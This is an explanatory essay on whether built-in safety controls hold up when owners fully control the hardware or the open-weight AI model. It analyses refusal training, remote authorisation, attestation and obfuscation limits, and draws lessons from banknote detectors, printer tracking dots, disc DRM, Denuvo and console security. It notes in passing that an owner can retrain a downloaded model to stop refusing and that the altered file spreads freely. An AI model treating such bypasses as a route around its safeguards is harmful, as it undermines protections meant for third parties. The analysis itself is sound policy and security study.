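# Can safety controls survive on hardware and models the user fully owns?

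## What an embedded control is and why ownership weakens it

An embedded control is a restriction that a maker builds into a device, program or AI model and intends to work even against the owner's wishes. For example, some photocopiers will not copy banknotes, and some game consoles will not play copied discs. Companies and legislators now want similar controls in things that could do much more damage, such as laboratory machines that make DNA and AI models that anyone can download.

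Suppose somebody asks an AI model for help making a dangerous pathogen. If the model runs on a company's server, the user receives only the text of a refusal. They can rephrase the question, but the company can log each attempt and close the account, and if one phrasing works, the company can change its software that night for every customer at once. Now suppose the user has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters anyone can copy, run and alter, to their own computer. The model may refuse in exactly the same words, but everything that produced the refusal is now on the user's own disk.

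That gives the owner several powers that a remote user lacks. The owner can inspect the device or model by reading the stored program or opening the case, and can alter it by changing the software, swapping a part or training the model further. The owner can disconnect it, so that it sends no reports and receives no updates, and can then retry a refused request ten thousand times without anyone tracking the attempts. The owner can also keep an old version, which undoes the main advantage of running a service, the operator's ability to repair mistakes. A fix for an owned machine reaches only the owners who accept it. The rest of the installed base, meaning the devices and model copies already in owners' hands, keeps the flaw.

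A bypass, in what follows, is any way of making the artifact do what its control forbids.

### Four designs

Designers have answered this problem in roughly four ways, and each rests on a different bet about the owner.

The simplest kind of embedded control is *local refusal*, in which the device or model uses its own built-in check to decline a job. A copier's banknote detector works this way, and so does refusal training, which teaches an AI model to decline harmful requests while leaving its knowledge in place. This relies on the owner being unable to alter the check, or not bothering to.

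Under *remote authorisation*, the device sends each job to an outside server and carries it out only after the server approves it. This recovers much of what the company had in the first version of the pathogen example. The owner doesn't hold the list of forbidden jobs, the operator sees repeated attempts, and a correction takes effect everywhere at once. But the part of the control that waits for permission is still on the owner's device. The design therefore depends on the owner being unable to make the device act without waiting, on a working connection, and on somebody being willing to run the server for as long as people use the device.

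*Tracing after the fact* lets the job run but leaves a mark or record that leads back to whoever ran it. A software seller might make each customer's copy behave slightly differently, so that a leaked copy identifies the leaker. This works only if the owner fears being found and can't remove the mark. It won't deter someone who doesn't expect to be around for the investigation, and it does little about irreversible harm.

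The fourth design is *leaving the capability out*. A maker can sell a machine without the necessary part, or train an AI model on data with the hazardous material removed. The owner then has no check to remove or secret to extract, and has to add what is missing. The maker is betting that this will be too expensive or require knowledge the owner doesn't have. Legitimate users lose the capability too.

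Real products mix these. A machine might refuse obvious cases locally, send doubtful ones to a server and keep a log of everything.

### Checking the machine from inside and from outside

Local refusal and remote authorisation both depend on the maker's software still being on the machine, unaltered. Software alone can't verify this, because an owner who can change a program can also change the program that checks it. The usual solution is a *root of trust*, a hardware component that checks all the machine's software and is assumed to be sound because nothing beneath it can check it.

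The familiar example is the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip on the main board of most personal computers. The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2012) describes it in *The coming civil war over general purpose computing*. The chip holds cryptographic keys. When the computer starts, the chip verifies a signature on the bootloader, the small program that launches the operating system. The bootloader then checks the operating system, which checks the programs that run on it, so all the later checks depend on the chip.

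Doctorow dislikes locked devices but likes this chip, because he distinguishes two ways of setting it up. In the one he calls "certainty", the owner decides whose signatures to trust, and the chip reports whether the software matches. In "lockdown", the chip arrives with the maker's list of trusted signatures and starts only software that matches it. The two setups can use identical electronics and differ in who writes the list. An embedded control needs lockdown, so the chip has to protect the machine against the person who physically has it and can open it up.

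*Remote attestation* lets an outsider make this check too. The root of trust measures what software is running, signs the result with a key meant never to leave the chip, and sends it to a verifier such as the server that approves jobs. The server can then reject any machine running altered software. The proof is reliable only while the key stays in the chip, because an owner who extracts it can sign a false result for a machine running altered software.

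*Tamper resistance* is how much skill, time and money it takes to defeat a control. *Tamper evidence* is a design that leaves a detectable trace when someone interferes, whether or not it stops them. Doctorow suggests a fragile housing that is hard to replace after manufacture, so that owners can tell whether a burglar or a government has been inside their computer. When the owner is the one interfering, the evidence is useful only if somebody else inspects the hardware. Tamper evidence could therefore be useful in aircraft and nuclear plants, which Doctorow notes are already subject to no-notice inspections, but not in home printers, which nobody inspects.

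### Two costs

How secure an embedded control is depends on whether anyone has bypassed it before, so two measures describe it better than one. The first is the skill, time and equipment that the first successful bypass requires. The second is how much of each a later bypass requires from someone who can use what the first person learned.

The effort needed to defeat a control the first time can differ greatly from the effort needed to defeat it again on other machines. One control might take a team of specialists a year to defeat, after which anybody can defeat it in five minutes with a downloaded file. Another might take a competent technician only a week, but require the same week of work on every machine. The first has far higher tamper resistance on the day of release, but the second may be stopping more people a few years later.

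Early copy protection shows how a control can become much easier for most people to bypass, even if it remains just as hard for an expert to break. *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), a talk to a hackers' congress in Berlin, describes how early software publishers put deliberate defects on floppy disks, or required a hardware plug or a bulky printed manual before the program would run. An expert about as skilled as the publisher's own engineers would take the program apart and release a version without the check. At first, people had to pass the altered copies on by hand. Once bulletin boards and mailing lists arrived, experts could share the bypass on its own, as what Doctorow calls "little crack files". Such a file is a packaged bypass, meaning one that someone has turned into a tool, part or file that people without the original skill can use.

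An embedded control is much weaker if all copies of a product share the same secret, because extracting it once opens every copy. If each device has its own secret and extracting it requires hands-on work, each additional device can still take a lot of work to break into, even after the method is public.

### What the mathematics rules out

All of this would matter less if a maker could scramble a program so thoroughly that the owner could run it but learn nothing else about it. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. The strongest version, the "virtual black box", requires that anything you could work out from the scrambled program, you could also work out by sending inputs to a sealed box and reading the outputs. Inspecting the program would then tell its owner no more than a remote user could learn by querying it.

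No general method can scramble every program so that a working copy reveals no more than queries to it would. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a proof first presented in 2001, constructs a family of programs whose source code stays essentially hidden from anyone who can only send queries. Anyone with a working copy, however scrambled, can quickly reconstruct that code.

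The main idea of the proof uses two small programs. The first contains two long random numbers, *a* and *b*. It returns *b* when given *a*, and zero when given anything else. The second takes a program as its input and returns 1 if that program turns *a* into *b*, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only query the two programs has practically no chance of guessing *a*, so they see only zeros and can't distinguish the first program from one that always returns zero. Someone who has a copy of the first program can feed it to the second and get a 1, which query access alone doesn't allow. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because a scrambled copy still turns *a* into *b*. The full proof combines the two programs into one.

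The theorem rules out a universal tool that could turn any program into a perfectly sealed version, but some simple programs can still be sealed. Under standard assumptions, for example, a password checker that accepts one string and rejects all others can hide that string. Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample "somewhat contrived" and say that a weaker kind of unintelligibility could still help protect software. It is less clear how far the impossibility extends beyond contrived programs. Goldwasser and Kalai argue in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that most programs of interest probably can't be perfectly sealed either if the attacker also has some related information. Owners often have such information, such as an older version of the same software.

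Researchers then turned to a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs give identical answers on every input but work differently inside, nobody can tell which is which after both are scrambled. This does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. But according to the survey of the field in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), an efficient scheme of this kind is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation, meaning that any other scrambling of comparable size would leak whatever it leaks. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction based on assumptions that cryptographers had good reason to believe.

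Nobody can use indistinguishability obfuscation for anything like a printer's firmware, let alone an AI model. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, welcomed the result but warned that simple calculations would take "multiple days", an estimate that now looks optimistic. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, puts the running time of the well-founded schemes at more than the tenth power of the security parameter, which is usually 100 or 120. For a parameter of 100, the tenth power is 1 followed by twenty zeros. A faster family, which Buterin covers in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), relies on much less tested assumptions and is still infeasible to run. A third, covered in *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), does without clean proofs and repeatedly reshuffles a program's logic. He says this approach has a "graveyard of failed attempts" behind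 it. The 2026 roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to build a practical version, aims at programs that take at least 64 bits of input, the equivalent of eight characters of plain text.

If the speed problem were solved, a maker could in principle fuse an AI model and its refusals into one sealed program that the owner could run but not retrain. This would be a much better embedded control than any that exists, but still weaker than a control on a server. Buterin points out that an obfuscated program can't prevent its own copying, so it can't reliably keep a record of anything. It can't count failed attempts, because the owner can always go back to a fresh copy, and it can't expire when a better version comes out. In a machine, obfuscation can hide how a check reaches its answer, but it can't ensure that the motors and heaters follow that answer.

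The mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how long a practical control will last. The 2001 theorem concerns perfect secrecy for every possible program, whereas the control in a copier only has to withstand the people who use copiers. The theorem doesn't measure how hard it is to defeat any particular product. We could learn more from indistinguishability obfuscation if it were practical to run.

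### Can a general-purpose computer refuse one job?

Doctorow's 2011 talk makes a broader argument that doesn't need the theorem. He starts from a rule of thumb that usually serves legislators well, which is that you can remove features from complicated, specialised things but not from simple, general ones. A law can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. No sensible law would require a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, because nobody knows how to make one. Doctorow argues that a computer is like the wheel in this respect, although legislators treat it like the car because it is complicated. A computer can run any program you can write for it, and engineers don't know how to build one that runs every program except the one people fear.

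The same job can be programmed in endlessly many ways, and Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, shows that no procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program will do a given thing. So a filter has to let some bad jobs through, block some good ones, or both.

Doctorow argues that the restricted appliances companies sell are complete computers with extra software that monitors the owner and intervenes. That software has to hide and resist removal, or the owner would switch it off. It therefore depends on a secret stored in the owner's house. Doctorow also thinks it makes everyone less safe, since an intruder who takes over the hidden software can use it to hide too. He expected the demand for such restrictions to spread from films and music to 3D printers and biological machines, and it has. In 2026, New York considered a bill to require gun-blocking software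 in 3D printers. *3D Printer Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) called this "the same problem as DRM" (digital rights management, or copy protection) and cited Doctorow's talk.

Doctorow's argument is strongest where the control is only software on an ordinary computer. It is weaker where a designer can leave a capability out of the hardware, as a carmaker can leave a feature out of a car. The argument also combines two claims. The first, that nobody can build a computer inherently unable to run one particular program, is close to a fact about computing. The second, that add-on restrictions always fail almost at once, is a historical claim that could be checked against dates.

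A control may still be worth having if it stops most people but not everyone. Doctorow partly concedes that firmware locks can stop most people when he writes that they "aren't very effective against dedicated attackers", since most people aren't dedicated attackers. If someone idly tries to copy a banknote on the office copier, is refused and goes back to work, the control has succeeded, even though a professional forger could have got past it.

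The reply that a control still keeps most people out depends on how hard the bypass is to reuse and on the kind of harm. Most people stay out because a bypass takes skill or effort they don't have, and a packaged bypass supplies both. If the damage adds up person by person, as with casual counterfeiting, stopping ninety-nine people in a hundred removes most of it. Stopping the same ninety-nine helps less when one person can do nearly all the damage, as with a pathogen, though it still helps somewhat to have fewer people who could do it. In both cases the control burdens honest owners. The floppy-disk buyers in Doctorow's history lost working backups and the use of a port on the back of the computer, while people with the cracked version lost nothing.

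## Banknote detection in copiers, printers and image editors

A modern colour copier will probably refuse to copy a banknote, and some printers and image editors will refuse to process an image of one. This kind of local refusal burdens honest owners much less than the floppy-disk locks did, and central banks have relied on it for about thirty years.

For centuries, counterfeiters needed artistic skill, a press and a lot of money. The National Academies' *Background and Motivation for the Study*, part of a report for the US agency that prints banknotes, says this changed in the 1980s, when copiers and graphics software began to let ordinary people imitate the look of a note cheaply. In the early 1990s, according to the trade publication Currency News, the central banks of the G10, a group of eleven large economies, set up a group to study colour copiers and scanners.

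### The rings

Copiers look for a mark made of five small rings. The central banks didn't announce it. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked it out in February 2002, a few weeks after euro notes entered circulation. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a one-page slide, explains that the copiers search for circles about a millimetre across and then test whether they sit in a particular arrangement. His name for the pattern combines "euro" with the constellation Orion. The German mark notes among his examples date from the 1990s, so the rings are older than the euro.

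Banknote designers usually hide the rings in the artwork. On a £20 note of the time, the rings looked like musical notation, and on the US $20 they were the zeros in scattered tiny yellow "20"s.

In *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, the security researcher Richard Clayton (2004) reported that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to trigger banknote detection in at least one copier. That copier was recognising the pattern, so it would have treated any document with the same circles as currency. Clayton also repeated a claim, which he called hearsay, that the Japanese company Omron had invented the pattern, and another unconfirmed claim that the way the groups of circles fit together identifies the issuing bank.

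### The software module

Rings that stop a copier don't help if the forger has a scanner, a home computer and a printer that don't respond to them. In May 2000 the G10 governors authorised a group of central banks to develop a system for personal computers. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced the resulting Counterfeit Deterrence System in March 2004 in *Central banks and technology industry join combat banknote counterfeiting*. The group, called the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), now has 36 members.

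Manufacturers receive the system as a closed software module, which they build into their products without seeing how it works. Adobe put it in Photoshop CS and Jasc put it in Paint Shop Pro. Both companies said they had no access to the source code or the details of the algorithm.

At first people assumed that the module looked for Kuhn's rings. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher, tested this for *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) and found that the rings were neither necessary nor sufficient, and probably played no part. The two programs also made the same decisions on borderline images, which suggested that they shared code. He found the stock-market symbol of Digimarc, an American watermarking company, in that code, and news reports later confirmed that Digimarc had written the detector for the central banks. Currency News describes Digimarc's digital watermark, a machine-readable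 signal embedded in the note's artwork, as the central part of the system. Digimarc (2022) announced that its contract with the CBCDG would run to the end of 2029.

How the detector decides is still secret. Murdoch noticed that it processed obvious banknotes and obvious non-banknotes quickly but took a few seconds longer on doubtful images. He inferred that it runs a series of tests and stops once the score is clearly high or low. This is a guess based on timing, and the current version may work differently.

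The secrecy doesn't make the module much harder to tamper with. Murdoch found its code difficult to analyse but expected bypassing it to be comparatively easy. He also mentioned reports that people were already getting banknote images past the software the same year the central banks announced it.

### A protected object that carries its own mark

Banknotes are unusually easy to recognise because the central banks that want them recognised also design them, and can print whatever signal a detector needs on every new note. The detector only has to find that signal, not work out what a picture is for or whether it looks enough like money to fool a shopkeeper. Legislators who want gun-blocking software in 3D printers cite banknote detection as a precedent, even though gun parts aren't designed to be recognised.

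The set of protected objects is also small. Many of the CBCDG's members share the euro, which has seven denominations, so there are probably a few hundred designs at most. New designs appear every few years, and the central banks know about them long before anyone else.

Very few honest people need a full-quality copy of a banknote. The CBCDG says that in countries where the technology restricts copying, the central bank or another authority will supply approved images to those who do, such as advertisers and publishers. Almost everyone else can use the equipment without ever being refused. Murdoch couldn't get the software to produce a false alarm. Avoiding false alarms seems to have been necessary for getting the software into products, since Adobe said it had turned down earlier versions because they flagged too many innocent images.

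A detector that rarely raises false alarms will usually miss more real cases, and Murdoch thought the designers chose this tradeoff on purpose. Central banks can tolerate it because one missed note does limited damage, and the copy still has to get past a cashier and eventually a bank's sorting machine.

### Adoption without a general mandate

In July 1998 the European Central Bank (ECB) recommended European legislation and an international convention to make banknote detection compulsory in colour copiers and other reproduction equipment. No member state required it at the time. The ECB's *Report on the Legal Protection of Banknotes in the European Union* (1999) cited only one country outside the Union with such a rule, Singapore, which had banned imports of copiers without anti-counterfeiting devices from May 1997.

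The same report recommends a law despite the working group's doubts about it. The group thought that legislation would be hard to draft, quick to go out of date, difficult to enforce and easy for counterfeiters to get round. It might be better seen as an "expression of policy objectives and determination" than as an effective tool. Voluntary agreements had meanwhile worked for high-quality colour copiers, because Japanese companies made virtually all of the advanced machines and belonged to a single trade association, so the central banks could negotiate with nearly the whole industry at once.

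The central banks took much the same approach with personal computers, which involved many more companies. They gave the module away, according to *Don't bother trying to scan and print your banknotes*, a summary of press reports by the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (Route Fifty, 2004) quotes the Federal Reserve as saying that the group was "soliciting the support" of the industry.

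The EU's anti-fraud office had considered a bill at the ECB's request, but in May 2004 a Commission spokeswoman told European Voice (2004) that it was "on ice" while officials waited to see whether voluntary agreements were enough. An ECB expert told the newspaper that legislation could return if the talks failed. That August, the ECB's *Euro banknotes* (2004) reported a public consultation on making the modules mandatory for manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software across the EU.

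The CBCDG describes adoption as voluntary. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a number of countries are considering legislation, import restrictions or preferences in government purchasing. The EU's legal requirement applies later, to those who handle cash. The ECB (2010) notes that a 2001 regulation obliged banks and similar institutions to withdraw any euro note they had good reason to think was counterfeit.

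Manufacturers accepted a control that did nothing for their sales because it was free, it annoyed almost no customers, a handful of companies controlled much of the market, and refusing might have led to a law. It is unclear how much the threat of a law mattered. The copier agreements came before any European bill, which suggests that the threat wasn't essential for copiers.

### What the counterfeiting figures can show

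There is no good measurement of how many counterfeits the detectors prevent. The most obvious measure would be a count of refused jobs, but the CBCDG says its technology can't track what people do with their computers. This protects users' privacy, but it also means nobody knows how often the system refuses a job or what the person does next.

According to the National Academies, digital methods accounted for less than 1 percent of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54 percent in 2005. Worldwide, the digital share of counterfeit US notes had reached nearly 35 percent. We can't infer much about the software module from these figures, because it was only about a year old by the end of that period. Copier detection may have pushed some casual counterfeiters towards home computers that had no detector, but they might have moved anyway because the equipment was getting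 so much better and cheaper. National Research Council's *Counterfeiting Technology Trends* (2006) compares a professional image-processing system that cost about $1 million in 1981 with more capable software that cost less than $2,000 by 2006, including the computer.

While the digital share of counterfeits rose, the total value of fake notes passed in the United States was approximately constant, according to the National Academies. They put it at roughly $40 million to $50 million a year, although their figure for fiscal 2005 is $56 million. Most of the change seems to have been in how people made the notes. Without detection, the total might have risen as printers improved, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

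The rate of euro counterfeiting has fallen much more than the number of counterfeits. The ECB recovered about 618,000 counterfeits in the year to June 2004, when some 9 billion genuine notes were in circulation, or roughly 69 per million. Agence Europe's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes detected remains very low* (2024) gives 467,000 counterfeits for 2023, or 16 per million, and Cyprus Mail's *Euro banknotes remain highly secure as counterfeit rates drop* (2026) gives 14 per million for 2025.

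| Period | Counterfeit euro notes recovered | Per million genuine notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2003 to June 2004 | about 618,000 | about 69 |
| 2023 | 467,000 | 16 |

The counterfeiting rate fell by more than three quarters, but the number of counterfeits fell by only about a quarter. The rest of the improvement comes from growth in the number of genuine notes, which had roughly tripled by 2023. In 2004 the ECB attributed the growth in circulation mainly to hoarding and demand from abroad, and hoarded notes lower the counterfeiting rate without preventing any counterfeiting.

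Even the one-quarter drop has several possible causes. The ECB began issuing a second series of notes with improved security features in 2013, and central banks now test whether cash-handling machines catch fakes. Police have closed workshops, and people have moved many payments from cash to cards. The CBCDG itself calls its system one layer among several.

The best evidence on the other layers comes from counterfeit US dollars. Counterfeiters can buy much the same copiers and printers anywhere, but the National Academies report that cash handlers abroad check dollars more carefully than Americans do. Fooling them typically takes traditional printing methods, good paper and a large operation, which is easier for police to find. In fiscal 2005, authorities seized about four times as much counterfeit US currency abroad as criminals passed there. Inside the United States, criminals passed about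 four times as much as authorities seized. The comparison is imperfect because seizures also depend on police effort, but it suggests that an attentive cashier can stop the casual counterfeiter whether or not the printer does.

Detectors in office equipment can do little about professionals. The ECB's *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025) repeats a European Commission warning that high-quality counterfeit euros and separate imitation security features are for sale online. The ECB's *Press release on euro banknote counterfeiting in 2025* (2026) says that most counterfeits are easy to spot, so some people are evidently still making crude copies. Detection has therefore not eliminated casual counterfeiting, and the published figures do not show whether its effect has been large or small.

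### Tracking dots

Printer makers have also used tracing against counterfeiters. Many colour laser printers and copiers mark every page with a grid of tiny yellow dots that are too faint to notice on white paper.

The practice became widely known in November 2004, when PC World magazine reported that Xerox and other companies were encoding serial numbers this way to help governments identify counterfeiters. In October 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, published the code for one Xerox line, the DocuColor. The dots encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, but an investigator would still need sales or service records to link the printer to a person.

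Dutch police were using the code before it was public. In October 2004, the computer press reported that they were working with Canon to trace a gang suspected of printing forged train tickets on a colour laser printer.

The Reality Winner case is more famous, but it is a weaker example of tracing a document through printer dots than people often suppose. In 2017 Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked a classified report to The Intercept, a news site, which published scans of the printout. Outside researchers read a serial number and a printing time from the dots in the scans. But according to the FBI's affidavit, an ordinary check of office records showed that six people had printed the report and that Winner's work computer had email contact with the news site. The dots could have led investigators to the printer, but the affidavit doesn't rely on them.

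The privacy objection to tracking dots is that they go on everything the machine prints, including political leaflets and anonymous complaints, usually without the owner's knowledge, whereas banknote detection affects only people who try to copy money. In 2008 Franco Frattini, then the European commissioner for justice, told the European Parliament that identifying people through such marks might violate their right to privacy. The dots may also expose other people more than counterfeiters, because the publicly decoded dots come from laser machines, while the National Academies named ink-jet as the main technology for cheap imitation dollars.

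In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released free software that masks the tracking dots, intending it for whistleblowers. A forger with a laser printer can also download this ready-made bypass.

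## Copy protection on discs, PC games and consoles

Copy protection has to withstand far more people than banknote detection does. Millions of people want films and games without paying for them, and some of those best able to break the protection do it for fun. Most of these breaks happened in public, so we know fairly precisely how long each design lasted.

Most digital rights management (DRM) relies on encryption, which works well when two people share a key and want to keep a message from a third. With DRM, the intended recipient is also the person who must not get the key. A disc player needs the key to play the disc, but the studio wants to keep that key from the buyer who owns the player. A stronger cipher doesn't solve this problem. The designer can make the key harder to extract or plan for what happens after someone extracts it.

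| System | On sale | First major public break | What the maker could do next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DVD | 1996 | October 1999 | Very little |
| HD DVD and Blu-ray | 2006 | December 2006 | Revoke leaked keys on future discs |
| Denuvo (PC games) | September 2014 | December 2014 | Strengthen the protection on later games |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Correct the chip in new units |
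| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Nothing for the affected model |

### Discs and key revocation

DVDs went on sale in Japan in late 1996, protected by the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each player manufacturer received its own secret key from a set of about 400. Every disc also had its own key and stored about 400 encrypted copies of it, one for each player key. If a manufacturer's key leaked, the studios could leave the copy encrypted for that key off future discs, and that manufacturer's players could not play those discs.

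In October 1999, a group that included Jon Lech Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, released DeCSS, a free program that copied films from DVDs without their protection. The group had a key from one company's software player. Leaving that key off new discs would have achieved little, because other programmers worked out many of the remaining keys within weeks. The cryptographer Frank Stevenson then showed that CSS was so weak that an ordinary PC could find a disc's key in under a minute without any player key. The studios could have left every leaked key off new discs, but then many of the players in people's homes would not have played new films, and the studios still would have had no way to protect the discs already sold.

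The companies behind Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD wanted to revoke keys without harming so many customers. Their Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which came out in 2006, has a much stronger cipher and can give each player its own set of keys. Each disc carries a block of data from which any player can compute the disc's key unless it has been revoked. The method comes from a 2001 paper by Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech. They showed that a publisher can revoke any *r* players with at most 2*r* − 1 entries in the block, however many players are in use. Revoking a thousand players out of a billion therefore takes fewer than two thousand entries.

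AACS, the copy protection used on HD DVDs, lasted less than a year. In December 2006 an anonymous programmer released a tool for copying the discs, and by February 2007 another programmer had found a single key that could decrypt every AACS disc then on sale. The licensing body demanded that websites remove the key, and in May users of the news site Digg responded by posting it so often that the site stopped deleting it.

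The licensing body also used revocation as intended. In April 2007 it announced that it was revoking the software players involved, and their owners could install a free update. The first discs to exclude the old versions were due in late May. About a week before those discs reached the shops, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, had a program that could copy them.

Revocation still changed how people broke the system. Anyone who published a key after 2007 could expect to lose it, so people with working keys had a reason to keep them private and sell the results. People who wanted to copy their own Blu-rays then usually needed a commercial program with regular updates, whereas DVD owners could use the same free tool indefinitely. Secrecy also made revocation harder, because the licensing body can revoke only the keys it can identify.

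This did little to protect the films. One person with a working program could copy a disc and put the film online, where everybody else could watch it without bypassing the protection. Four Microsoft engineers had made this point in their 2002 "darknet" paper. Revocation makes further discs harder to copy, but one successful copy of each film is enough. An AI model retrained to stop refusing is also a file and spreads in the same way.

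Later versions also caused problems for honest customers. The rules for Ultra HD Blu-ray, launched in 2016, required PCs to play the discs inside a protected area of an Intel processor. People were sharing decrypted copies by 2017. Intel later dropped that feature from its desktop processors, so people who bought a newer PC could not play their discs on it with licensed software.

### A few weeks of protection for PC games

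Denuvo, an Austrian company that now belongs to the security firm Irdeto, promises game publishers much less than the disc designers promised the studios. Its software mixes checks into each game's own code, so removing them takes a long time and crackers must repeat much of the work for the next game. The first protected title came out in September 2014, and a Chinese group cracked a protected game that December. Publishers kept buying Denuvo because a game earns much of its money soon after release, so the protection can succeed even if everyone can get a cracked copy by the end of the year.

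William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure what that delay is worth. His study, in the journal *Entertainment Computing*, covers 86 games with Denuvo released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he estimated the relative fall in sales from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

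Volckmann also had to estimate how a cracked game would have sold without the crack. According to TechSpot, his method relies on the more or less random timing of cracks. If nothing about a game determines when its protection fails, games cracked in their second week should otherwise resemble games still intact at that point, and the difference in sales shows the effect of the crack. heise online's *Games* reports that he checked for traits that might spoil this comparison and found none, and that neither a higher price nor better user ratings led to a faster crack.

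Once a crack was available, a game earned about 19 percent less in an average week than it would have without one. The total loss depended on how many sales were still to come. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports estimated losses of about 20 percent of total revenue for a crack in the release week, 5 percent for one after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve.

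These figures also roughly indicate how quickly games sell. If a crack always took 19 percent of the remaining revenue, and a crack after six weeks took 5 percent of total revenue, about a quarter of the revenue was still to come at that point. That share could be higher, since heise online says the weekly gap shrinks with time. Volckmann suggested publishers remove Denuvo after twelve weeks, when it brings in almost nothing and still annoys paying customers.

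The study is useful evidence that an imperfect control can pay for itself, but reviews are only a rough guide to sales, and publishers chose which games to protect. The result also depends on the harm being short-lived. Twelve weeks of protection are worth a lot for a new game but much less for something that will be just as dangerous in five years.

Games protected by Denuvo have not always stayed uncracked for twelve weeks. In October 2017, Bruce Schneier's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* linked to a report of one such crack, and a reader commented that it made the protection "commercially useless". By Volckmann's later estimates, the reader was about right, because a crack in the first week costs a publisher nearly all the revenue Denuvo could have saved.

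The protection then improved. By the early 2020s one anonymous cracker, known as Empress, was producing most of the prominent cracks of new Denuvo games. After Empress stopped in 2023, many new releases went uncracked for a long time. The protection held partly because few people had the skill and patience to remove it, so a newcomer could change the situation quickly.

In 2025, an anonymous cracker called voices38 began removing Denuvo from recent games, including Doom: The Dark Ages that year and Resident Evil Requiem in early 2026. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End* calls a crack within weeks of launch "unheard of", although the 2017 crack was much faster. In late 2025, two groups called MKDev and DenuvOwO produced a bypass that leaves Denuvo in place but makes its checks pass when they should fail.

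This second bypass did more damage because it carried over from one game to the next. Denuvo's main strength had been making crackers repeat the work for every title. In spring 2026, TechSpot reported that people were bypassing Denuvo in major new games within hours. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* describes a bypass for Capcom's Pragmata that appeared two days before the game's release. By then, the piracy forum CrackWatch listed every Denuvo game except virtual-reality titles as cracked or bypassed.

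Publishers may not have been losing the full 20 percent, because the early versions of the bypass required players to switch off important security features on their own computers, which kept some pirates away. Later versions had lighter requirements. Volckmann's sample ends in 2022, so we can't use it to estimate how many buyers a free but risky copy attracts.

Irdeto said in March 2026 that it was working on stronger versions of Denuvo. In April, Denuvo and the publisher 2K added a regular online check to several games, including NBA 2K26, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*. Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* reports that the game's permission token expires after 14 days, and the game then won't start until it connects to a server for a new one.

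This change makes Denuvo rely less on software on the player's PC blocking the game and more on a server authorising it. Tom's Hardware says that the new bypass can't imitate the server's reply, but that someone who fully cracks a game could remove the code that requests it. The check therefore pushes pirates back to cracking games one by one, which is slower and which Denuvo was designed to make difficult. It also stops paying customers from playing if they are offline for too long or if the servers fail.

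### Consoles

Console makers have more control than Denuvo because they design the whole machine. They also have a strong reason to protect it, since they often sell the console at a loss and earn the money back on games. On earlier consoles, a pirate could defeat the protection with a modchip, a small circuit board fitted inside the machine. Modchips cost roughly $50, about as much as one new game, so a pirate saved money from the second game onward.

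In his 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen, a security engineer on Microsoft's Xbox team, said the team wanted an attack to cost more than a pirate would save on games. This aim is more modest than making an unbreakable console, and easier to test. The comparison applies to each pirate, so an attack that only its inventor can carry out does the company little harm.

3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) compares Chen's task to building a nuclear shelter that stands on enemy territory but opens easily for anyone with the right key. Unlike most designers of PC security, Chen's team had to assume that the owner might open the case and attack the circuits.

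Microsoft protected each layer of software on the Xbox One, released in 2013, separately, according to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), which summarizes a conference talk from the same year. Each layer was tied to keys that change between versions, so someone who broke one version could not use that to decrypt or run the next. Microsoft could then repair the broken layer with an update. The only layer it could not update was the root of trust, a start-up program fixed permanently in the main chip, so it kept that program tiny and simple.

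Chen said in 2019 that pirates had broken every earlier console, and that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 were the first to last nearly six years. He overstated the PlayStation 4's record, because people had been running pirated games on consoles with older system software since 2018. The Xbox One lasted more than twelve years, until the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a full break of the original model in March 2026. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) describes this as the console's first major hack.

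No update can repair the flaw, because it is in the permanent start-up program. But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says the attack doesn't work on the later One S and One X, and that most people would struggle to repeat it at home because the hardware work is difficult. Microsoft had also ended production of all Xbox One models by the end of 2020. By the team's own standard, the protection has arguably still not failed, since few people would go to that much trouble to avoid paying for old games.

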